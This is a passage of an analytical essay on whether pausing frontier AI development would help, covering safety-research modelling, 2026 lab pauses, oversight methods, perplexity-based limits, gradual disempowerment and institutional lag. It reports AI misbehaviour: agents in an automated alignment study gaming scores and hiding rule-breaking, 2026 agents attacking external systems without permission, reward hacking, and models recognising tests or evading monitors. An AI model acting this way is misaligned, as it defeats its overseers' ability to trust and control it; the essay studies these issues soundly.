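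More safety research does not always require a delay. In Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the developer takes the extra compute from customers instead of from capability research. Over the 18 months, customers lose 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received, but no advance is delayed. The risk falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if it starts lower. These results rely on the same invented figure for the productivity of safety research, so they are no better as forecasts. Even so, supporters should compare a pause with making companies spend more on safety.

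*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the monthly risk below a set level and to delay no advance by more than a year. Gan's limit is about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would by itself be about 57 times as dangerous as the combined limit allows. Researchers would need to halve that danger almost six times. With every chip working on safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction would take about 17 months.

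That fits within the 30 months available, though the developer also needs some compute to build the models. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, it would not fit, and a regulator could not keep both promises under any plan. The regulator would have to make them before knowing how productive the research would be.

### How delay can add danger

Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months. The step hazard stays the same, but each model is in use for longer, which adds state hazard. In Gan's scenario, each kind of hazard makes up half of the total. If development took twice as long and researchers learned nothing from the extra time, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75 to 87.5 per cent.

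The timing of a pause matters even if research goes well. At the start of Gan's 18 months, the models in use are fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead, so a month's pause reduces *H* by 0.117. From about month 16, a pause with safety research at its usual level adds more danger than it removes. At the end, a month with the most capable model in use would carry a risk of over 40 per cent, and there would be no later steps for new safety knowledge to make safer.

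These figures assume that people keep using the most capable model throughout the pause. Taking it out of use would remove much of the danger, which is a good reason for a late pause to cover use inside companies as well as training.

The AI Futures Project would rather save most of the slowdown for late in the period. It thinks moving too fast is most dangerous then, and that extra time is also more useful because the AI systems are smart enough to help with alignment and governance.

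Gan tested a version of this idea by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and that half of all safety knowledge goes out of date along the way. With either assumption alone, the best time for a year's pause was within about two months of the start. With both, it was around month 9, and waiting until then lowered the final risk from 30 to 27 per cent. An early pause therefore loses little in this model, even when later research is better. But safety research could become far more than three times as productive if AI systems learn to do most of it themselves.

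### Safety research done by AI

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents can already do some of this research. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Those models were very small, with roughly two to seven billion weights.

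Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would search the literature, write up a method, train the model for about half an hour on a single chip and receive its scores on three to five public tests. Then it would try again, using what it and the other agents had learned.

Chen and colleagues guarded against methods that only appeared to work. The agents never saw the test questions, and one additional test was hidden from them entirely. A separate copy of Claude read their code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, because a model can look very safe by refusing every request.

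The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one, according to a summary by Anthropic, where part of the team works. They improved results on the hidden test for all ten problems and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The variety of tests was important because when the agents worked towards a single test, their improvements did not carry over to others.

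Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents, which cost about $4 an hour, beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the agents because they made about 150 scored attempts per problem and only the best one counted, while the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

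In a test closer to a company's real work, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours it closed 65 per cent of the gap on the same ten problems, nearly as much as the 72 per cent that Anthropic's full alignment training closed in the released version. The comparison covers only measurable problems.

Some of the agents cheated. A monitor found attempts in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs. In these, agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, imitated the tests in their training data or hid that they had broken a rule. The monitor was also Claude, so it may have missed some attempts. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would survive a long period of further reinforcement learning.

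The study's biggest limit is its choice of problems. All ten already had public tests, but some of the hardest questions in alignment have none, such as how to check an AI's work when nobody understands it well enough to grade it. The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the result more accurately.

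The agents made progress on models that already existed, which in one respect supports the case for a pause. Belrose could fairly reply that building the agents took three more years of capability research, so a pause in 2023 would have prevented the study.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did with their pauses

In 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic attacked external computer systems they had no permission to access. Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. A model can evidently do well on the tests researchers have thought of and still behave badly in a situation they haven't considered. Both companies paused some of their work that summer, which provides a little real-world evidence about what developers do with extra time.

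For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the company said it used the time to strengthen its research environments, look for weaknesses in them and extend its monitoring. It held back its largest planned run for longer and later reported that it had restarted the run on 28 August.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also introduced monitoring tools that should alert its safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and automatically stop the activity if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. Many jobs involving its Astra models stayed on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment work first, which makes sense if the aim is to let safety research catch up.

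For several weeks, Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks a model practises on. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company spent that time building a classifier, a program that monitors a model's actions for signs of trouble. It tried to design the classifier so that training would not reward the model for evading it. By the end of August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for human review and others needed a newer version of the classifier.

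Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that researchers who normally work on pre-training took on safeguards and security, while product teams stopped developing new features. The pause did not cause all of these changes, since Fortune reports that the engineers began moving in April. Anthropic later delayed its next model to make time for more work of the same kind.

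Most of the known work from August was about containing models and monitoring them more closely. This makes current models less dangerous, but in Gan's model it adds to *S* only if it also protects people from later AI models. Anthropic itself warns that as models advance, it gets harder to monitor them and to prevent reward hacking, in which a model exploits the scoring system instead of doing the task.

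OpenAI learned some things about alignment from its failures. It added a hacking exercise with no permitted solution to its tests, to see whether a model will go after something else, and it is trying to remove training environments that encourage bad behaviour. It still calls alignment "unsettled science". It stopped training its most capable models again in September, so the two-week pause in August had not been enough.

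No outside group is known to have measured whether the pauses made either company's models safer. METR published a review of OpenAI's incident, and Anthropic was planning a similar one in early September, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Such a review can establish what went wrong, but to measure an improvement, evaluators would need to run the same tests before and after a pause, including some the company had not prepared for.

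METR's November estimate covered Anthropic's progress on capabilities, and there is no similar estimate for safety. Embedded evaluators could eventually provide one, and Amodei says they have started work at Anthropic. But thezvi complains that the companies, partly to protect their intellectual property, have not given evaluators all the employee-like access they promised.

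## Whether people can stay in control of far more capable systems

After a year's pause, people would be about as intelligent as before. If developers then built systems far more capable than any person, people would face the same problem of control a year later, unless something else had changed. Researchers might have found better methods of oversight, or learned to use trusted AI systems as overseers. People might also have become more capable themselves. If none of this were enough, governments or developers could set a lasting limit on how capable AI may become.

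### Human overseers and AI overseers

Chain-of-thought monitoring, in which researchers read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, is one of the main ways to oversee models today. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks this monitoring may become less effective as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI essay of 22 November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki also expects future models to recognise more often that they are being tested. Good behaviour in a test would then be weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

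If these methods stop working above some level of capability, a pause below that level is useful even if research is slow, because the old methods still work while people look for new ones. The new methods will have to handle the volume of AI output as well as its difficulty. Someone who reads 250 words a minute can read 120,000 words in an eight-hour day, and a company running thousands of agents will produce far more than its staff can read.

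AI could do much of that reading. People would test one model until they trusted it, then have it review the work of a more capable model and pass anything suspicious to them. Once they trusted the second model, it could review a third. But the risk grows along the chain. If each model has a 95 per cent chance of being trustworthy when the one before it is, the chance that all of the first ten are trustworthy is about 60 per cent. Models from one company may also share blind spots, so a reviewer could miss the faults that matter most.

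Researchers could use a pause to plant known faults in a model's work and count how many a reviewer finds. Anthropic's 14-day trial leaves some room for such work. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that during the wait, the company can use a new model for safety and security research once it has judged the model safe to use internally.

Pachocki thinks AI systems could produce a sudden surge of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027. He expects AI to contribute a lot to alignment and monitoring too, but not fast enough to make it safe to accelerate pre-training as much as possible. If he is right, AI-assisted oversight will work only if developers also hold capability back.

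### Making people more capable

Education is too slow to help much during a short pause, since a child who started school on the day it began would leave university about 16 years later. Better tools, such as the proof checkers used in mathematics, could help much sooner. Anthropic has used Claude to cut a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. At ten seconds a line, one person would need more than 20 years of full-time work to read the longer version. Nobody has to read it, because the proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People need only check that the theorem at the top is the one they meant to prove.

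Such tools let people check work they could never do themselves. But most of what people want from AI is harder to state than a theorem. A computer cannot verify that an economic plan is good for a country until someone has defined "good" precisely enough to test.

Biological enhancement would change people directly. Parents using IVF might choose embryos with genes associated with higher intelligence, or researchers might develop drugs or brain implants that improve thinking. Children from selected embryos would take about 20 years to grow up, and the gains from present methods are likely to be small. Drugs and implants could arrive sooner but would need long safety trials. A pause to allow time for enhancement would therefore need to last decades, and the pause might delay enhancement too, since AI is speeding up biology.

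Even a large improvement would help only for a while if AI kept advancing faster than people. In the earlier example of rates, the improvement would raise the oversight limit once but wouldn't make the limit rise faster afterwards.

### OpenAI's proposed limit

In a post OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. This would work as a conditional pause. For the first threshold, they want the criteria to focus on monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing.

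Their limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, so it could last as long as people remain roughly as they are. In his own post, reproduced by NDTV Profit, Altman expects monitoring and alignment to hold back progress in the near term. He thinks society will have to decide soon afterwards how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

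The proposal contains no numbers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it or what would happen to a company that didn't. OpenAI was more specific about enforcement in 2023, when it suggested an international authority, modelled on the IAEA's nuclear inspectors, that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment.

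Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the new proposal relies on an agreement between laboratories, whereas Amodei wants a law. The two approaches are compatible, because a regulator needs something to measure. Amodei has welcomed OpenAI's suggestion of perplexity as a step towards a common measure of capability.

### How perplexity works

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by giving each possible next token a probability. Perplexity summarises how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, and lower is better. A model that always narrows the choice to ten equally likely tokens has a perplexity of 10, while one that is always certain and right has a perplexity of 1, as HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* (2026) explains.

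Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The model did as well as if it had guessed among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

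Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that, after pre-training, OpenAI measures its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of the training data. The table gives Pachocki's approximate scores. The middle columns convert them, assuming he used natural logarithms. "Typical probability" is one divided by the perplexity.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
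|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Models still to come | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | About 50% | Unknown |

Only ten percentage points separate the model behind the first ChatGPT, at 37 per cent, from one that began to solve open problems in mathematics, at 47 per cent. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score.

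A cap on perplexity has an advantage over a cap on compute because it would catch a model that learned more from the same number of chips, provided that the improvement came in pre-training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus and who says, in a personal capacity, that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

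### Why perplexity cannot show how far ahead of people AI is

Many improvements come after pre-training. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In between, OpenAI taught its models to reason at length before answering. This made them much more capable but, as Pachocki acknowledges, does not reduce perplexity. If governments had capped perplexity in 2023 at slightly better than GPT-4's level, OpenAI could still have made most of this progress.

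A model's perplexity also has no human score to compare with, because predicting the next token in a company's code is not anyone's job. Language models were probably better at it than most programmers long before they could replace a programmer, so a better-than-human perplexity is little evidence of whether people can still check a model's work.

Lewis doubts that any scale of AI capability has equal steps, and compares prediction accuracy to reaction time, which is related to human intelligence but does not change in proportion to it. Equal steps become even less comparable near the best possible score. No model can predict code perfectly, and nobody knows the minimum possible log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error. If the minimum were 0.60, going from 0.99 to 0.94 would remove about an eighth of the avoidable error, while going from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half. Pachocki expects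 small gains near the minimum to correspond to large leaps in intelligence, so a regulator would have to set the later limits much closer together without knowing where the minimum was.

Log-perplexity scores are difficult to compare across laboratories because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms of the probabilities they assign to its tokens add up to 30 for both. If one divides the passage into 30 tokens and the other into 40 shorter ones, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.75. That difference is about as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's mathematics model, but here it comes entirely from how the models split the text.

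Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, suggests dividing by the number of bytes in the text instead, which would solve this problem. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scores 0.819 on OpenAI's test, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures are comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokens and has access to OpenAI's test data, which other rivals lack. Labs also train on different mixtures of data, so a model could do badly on OpenAI's code but excel at something else. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

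A binding limit would make these weaknesses matter more. A company close to the limit could focus on later stages of training, or leave out data that would improve the score, and release a more capable model without breaking the rule. Perplexity would work better as a tripwire, with a large improvement requiring more tests before a company could continue. Ajeya Cotra of METR supports using perplexity in limits, and OpenAI itself wants to combine it with other evaluations. But a limit set relative to people needs at least one test that people take part in, such as whether experts given reasonable time and help can find serious errors in a model's work.

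do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, notes that Pachocki gave no starting date for a limit. Publishing the scores was still worthwhile. A laboratory can hardly agree to stop at a certain level if it refuses to say what level it has reached.

### How people could lose influence while AI obeys

People could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. People also influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but a government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools even if nobody votes for them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen what happens without it.

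The argument begins with the economy. About 60 per cent of US GDP goes to pay for work, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Most people earn money by being useful to someone else and spend it on what they want, so companies have to produce those things. If AI could do most jobs better and more cheaply, a company that insisted on careful human oversight of every decision would lose business to one that didn't. Wages would shrink as a share of the economy, and the people who used to earn them would lose influence. Some might live well on dividends or government payments but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In a worse case, AI businesses would outbid people for land and energy.

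States also need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army and police. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-powered state to today's rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and can be less responsive to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies could end up in the same position. Governments also know that police officers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces might never refuse, and good surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it formed.

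Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read and watch, harmful ideas could keep spreading even without healthy human followers.

Each of these changes makes the others harder to correct. If AI takes people's jobs, the obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on the state for money when it no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose the ability to control resources or affect events, and might even die out, even if no AI seized power and most decisions along the way seemed sensible.

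### Whether people would let it happen

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks this account leaves out politics. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the danger but none that would restrain it. In their account, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it, as they have with earlier technologies. The expectation of very powerful AI could cause major upheaval before the AI arrives.

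Jedlička is right that a steady slide is only one possible outcome. Strikes, new laws or a political revolt could interrupt it, and most Americans already think AI is developing too quickly. But Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push aside companies and countries that hold out, and protest to lose its power as employers and governments need people less. A general strike, for example, works because it stops the economy. If they are right, resistance has the best chance of succeeding early on, while people can still withhold something valuable.

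Good AI advisers might also help. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent a person's interests faithfully and keep up with faster systems. A delegate could warn its user when a contract or new law would gradually reduce their influence. But a manager who receives that warning may still automate a department because a competitor will if they don't. People who cannot understand the delegate's reasoning would also have to trust it.

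A pause on training would do less to prevent gradual loss of control than to prevent a model from escaping or deceiving its developer, because companies could go on replacing people with the models they already had. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work of managing gradual loss of control has to happen downstream, by managing how AI enters society and making sure that people can still meet their needs. A pause would at least limit the loss to what existing models can do. How much that helps depends on whether those models could replace most workers if given better software and robots.

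The length of a pause matters because people plan ahead. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and individuals to invest less in skills that AI may soon have, which weakens people's position before any automation happens. A six-month pause would hardly change an 18-year-old's choice of degree, but a lasting limit that everyone believed in could make many more skills worth learning.

Governments could also restrict AI's role by requiring that humans make important decisions, preventing AI systems from owning property, or taxing AI revenue to pay for human work. Kulveit and colleagues regard such measures mostly as stopgaps, because each gives up some benefit of AI. Companies will therefore look for ways around them, and countries that refuse to adopt them may become richer and stronger. Kulveit and colleagues also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. A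 pause would give people time to look for one, but the case for pausing would be stronger if a plan already existed and needed only time.

### Whether giving way to digital minds would be a loss

In November 2026, people in the AI field were arguing about what thezvi calls "Handoverism". The question is whether people can avoid handing power to superintelligence if developers build it. If they can't, perhaps nobody should build it. *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in an interview on 18 November, Altman said he and Brockman agreed that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", and warned that it could happen by accident or by design.

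In February Altman had said that he ultimately wanted to hand the leadership of OpenAI to an AI system. "I would never stand in the way of that," he said (Agarwal, 2026, *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI*). The two positions can be consistent, because a human board could dismiss an AI chief executive. But if competition led every large company to make the same choice, the economy would look a lot like the one Kulveit and colleagues fear.

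Some opponents of a pause do not think succession by AI would necessarily be a loss. They expect future AI systems to be thinking beings with their own relationships, discoveries and pleasures, and eventually to far outnumber humans. On this view, insisting that only the human future matters would be like a tribe insisting that only the tribe matters. The spread of farming destroyed the world of many hunter-gatherers, often violently, but a much larger human world followed. They can still want humans to survive and live in peace with AI, but they think the future could be good without humans in charge.

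This view is persuasive if AI systems can have experiences, but nobody knows whether they can. If they can't, a civilisation of machines could grow and invent forever with nobody to enjoy it, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "Disneyland with no children". Giving up control before finding out would be rash, and a pause would leave time to investigate.

Even if digital minds have good lives, the people they displace have not agreed to be displaced. The farming comparison strengthens this objection, because the hunter-gatherers who lost their land and lives were mostly not the people who benefited. Someone today may be happy to give up the familiar world for progress, but cannot make that choice for eight billion others.

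Supporters of succession can answer that no generation agrees to everything its children do, and that a pause also imposes a choice on people who wanted AI's benefits sooner. That is fair, but people can reverse a pause more easily than a loss of control. A short delay should also matter little to someone who mainly hopes for a digital civilisation lasting millions of years. Altman and Brockman say society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but propose no vote or other way to decide.

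## How laws, defences and institutions use extra time

Parliaments, regulators and courts would have to make many of the decisions that a pause is supposed to leave time for, and they usually work more slowly than AI companies. A pause might let them catch up, but it might also end before anyone has finished writing new laws.

### Why institutions fall behind

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn called this kind of delay cultural lag. He argued that machines and other material conditions usually change first, and the laws, customs and organisations suited to them change later. In between, people live by rules made for conditions that no longer exist. Americans, for example, kept clearing forests as if wood were unlimited long after a growing population and new industries had made it scarce. Ogburn thought they should have begun serious conservation by about 1875 but found little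 sign of it before 1904.

Some of Ogburn's explanations were mundane, such as most state legislatures meeting only every two years. Others were political, since the people who need a new rule are often not the people who have to agree to it or pay for it. Workers injured by factory machines once had to sue their employers, and many who won compensation in Illinois waited more than two years for the money. Ogburn suspected that laws making payment almost automatic would have come sooner if everyone had worked in a factory.

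Legal scholars call a modern version of this the pacing problem. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it as "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives AI as an extreme case. In four years, about as long as Congress can take to act on a single issue, models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

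Some of the delay is deliberate. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* explains that regulators often wait until they know more about a new technology, because the technology may come to nothing and rules written too early may be too strict or too weak.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Regulators who wait to learn what harm a technology will do can lose their chance to act. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, people can easily change a technology but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is hard to change because businesses, jobs and habits depend on it. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018).

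If Collingridge was right, waiting helps only when people learn from it and control does not get harder just as fast. A pause on training guarantees neither. Companies would keep selling their existing models, and customers would build more of their work around them. That would make the models harder to restrict, though it would also reveal more about the harm they do. If the pause also covered use, dependence would stop growing, but much of the learning would stop too.

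Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 he expected AI might one day help people make biological weapons or slip out of human control, but he could not tell what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents, so that legislators could use the evidence later. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. Disclosure laws were a sensible way to learn while waiting, but he worries that governments' early actions are at least a year behind AI.

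Collingridge looked for ways to keep a technology controllable, as Liebert and Schmidt (2010) explain in *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience*, though they warn that applying his criteria strictly might stop new technologies altogether. For AI, his advice is most useful when a developer decides how to release a model. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that anyone has been free to download.

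Regulators have also done better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, finds that rich democracies have controlled pollution well, even from new technologies, because new machines often emit familiar substances. Regulators usually acted late, for example after millions of dirty cars were on the road, but they caught up. They also did well with aviation and nuclear power, where accidents are hard to predict but a limited number of expert organisations run the equipment and almost everyone accepts strict precautions.

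Laws and institutions have done worst with unfamiliar ways of causing harm, effects that depend heavily on how people respond, and general-purpose capabilities. AI has all of these features. It shares one advantage with nuclear power, which is that few companies can train a frontier model and regulators know where to find them. But people agree much less about precautions for AI than for nuclear power, and catching up late works only if people can repair the damage done in the meantime.

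### From noticing a danger to spreading a defence

Institutions can also make a dangerous capability less harmful without restricting it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread. Adaptation requires people to notice what a new model can do, work out whom it could harm, build a defence and get it to everyone who needs it.

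In an invented example from computer security, a new model can find 1,200 flaws in a program that hospitals use, and the model's developer gives the program's maintainers access first. They repair 100 flaws a month, and hospitals take three months to install each repair. After nine months, criminals get an equally capable model. By then the hospitals have installed the repairs made in the first six months, which leaves 600 flaws open to attack.

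| Case | Flaws still open when criminals get the model |
|---|---|
| No change | 600 |
| Criminals get the model six months later | 0 |
| Maintainers repair 200 flaws a month | 0 |
| Hospitals install repairs after one month | 400 |
| Criminals get the model six months later, but repairs also start six months late | 600 |

Working twice as fast protects the hospitals as much as having six more months would, and the extra months don't help if the maintainers start work only after they end. The table's results apply only if no better model arrives. If a better model found another 1,200 flaws in month six, the maintainers would fall much further behind. A pause on training could prevent that, but the maintainers would still have to repair the flaws that existing models can find.

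Installing software fixes can be the weakest step. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted hospitals across England almost two months after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it used. AI can help people find flaws and write fixes faster, but a hospital may still have to test each fix and find a safe time to restart its machines.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, are fairly hopeful about the race between attackers and defenders. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they point out that automated tools have for years been far better than unaided people at finding software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, yet they became a core part of defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. They admit that earlier transitions were painful,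 as when 15-year-olds knocked major shopping sites offline, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. The precedent is therefore much more encouraging for a large software company than for a small hospital.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

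The buffer exists because the cost of a given capability falls quickly. Although training the best model gets more expensive each year, matching last year's best gets cheaper. Toner says a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. She thinks a permanent attempt to keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading would become just as invasive and would still fail.

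She would rather lengthen the buffer and use it. Developers can delay openly available versions of new models, and researchers can get better at predicting dangerous capabilities so that work on defences starts sooner.

If a leading model already has a dangerous capability, a pause on frontier training does not stop other developers from making cheaper copies. If nobody has trained such a model yet, a pause delays the danger but may also delay the discovery of what people need to defend against. To limit misuse by criminals, the best time to pause may therefore be after testing and before release, when the developer knows what the model can do and few other people have it. Fist and Khan point to Anthropic's Project Glasswing and the US government's 30-day early access programme as ways to find and repair software flaws before attackers get the same abilities. Use inside AI companies would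 remain a danger, as a Lawfare article warns.

Biological defences may need more time than any buffer provides. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, watching more closely for outbreaks and developing medicines that work against many viruses. A government could buy masks within months, but Amodei says a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and he wants regulators to prepare for faster approval. Regulators can move much faster in an emergency. They authorised the first covid vaccines within a year of the outbreak, though the virus was already spreading by then. Fist and Khan think AI may help attackers more than defenders in biology, because protective equipment and other safeguards might not be ready in time.

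One buffer period for biological threats has probably already begun. Toner quotes a document in which OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats.

Toner doubts that adaptation would be enough if several new dangers arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. That is a good reason to slow frontier AI, because if new capabilities arrived further apart, the same hospitals and health agencies could deal with the dangers of one before the next appeared. Toner also leaves loss of control out of her argument, since people have long experience of criminals with new tools but none of machines more capable than themselves.

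### What two pauses in biology achieved

Biologists have twice stopped risky research to make time for better rules. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, in which researchers join genetic material from different organisms. They worried about creating bacteria that made new toxins, had new resistance to antibiotics or carried genes from animal viruses. Nobody knew how likely such bacteria were to escape and spread. Laboratories largely complied, though no law required it.

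Seven months later about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on how to resume. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be. For riskier work, researchers would also use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and they would hold off on the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in June 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as evidence of safety grew.

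The guidelines had gaps. They bound institutions that received federal research money but not private companies, and Congress debated but did not pass a law that would have covered everyone. The organisers of Asilomar had also kept biological weapons off the agenda.

The other pause, on funding for some gain-of-function research, lasted more than five times as long. This research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, sometimes to learn how a virus might become more dangerous in nature. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier for mammals to catch through the air. It asked researchers already funded for such work to stop voluntarily, and the NIH later exempted some projects.

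The government spent the next 38 months assessing the risks and benefits and writing a policy. When the NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, the health department introduced a review for proposals likely to create, transfer or use enhanced pandemic pathogens. The review panel considered only a handful of projects in its first years and worked largely in secret. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the department had not made clear enough which research needed a review. The scheme did not cover privately funded laboratories.

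In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding again for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy. More than ten years after the first pause began, the government was still looking for satisfactory rules.

The shorter pause produced more durable rules, probably because the scientists who had stopped work wanted to resume it and wrote the conditions for doing so themselves. They could also use practical precautions, such as sealed rooms and weakened bacteria. In the gain-of-function dispute, some experts thought the experiments were not worth doing at all, and another year of assessment was unlikely to change their minds. AI developers could use a pause to agree on better security for model weights, as the biologists agreed on safer laboratories, but the question of whether anyone should build superintelligence is much more like the gain-of-function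 dispute.

The Asilomar and gain-of-function pauses also took place under conditions that frontier AI lacks. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, written while the gain-of-function pause was still running, explains that governments can control risky science through public funding, and that the researchers belong to small, closely connected networks. Private companies pay for most frontier AI, so a government could not stop it by withholding grants. The article also cautions that the absence of a disaster after Asilomar does not prove the scientists judged the risk correctly, since they may have been lucky.

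### When the law itself is late

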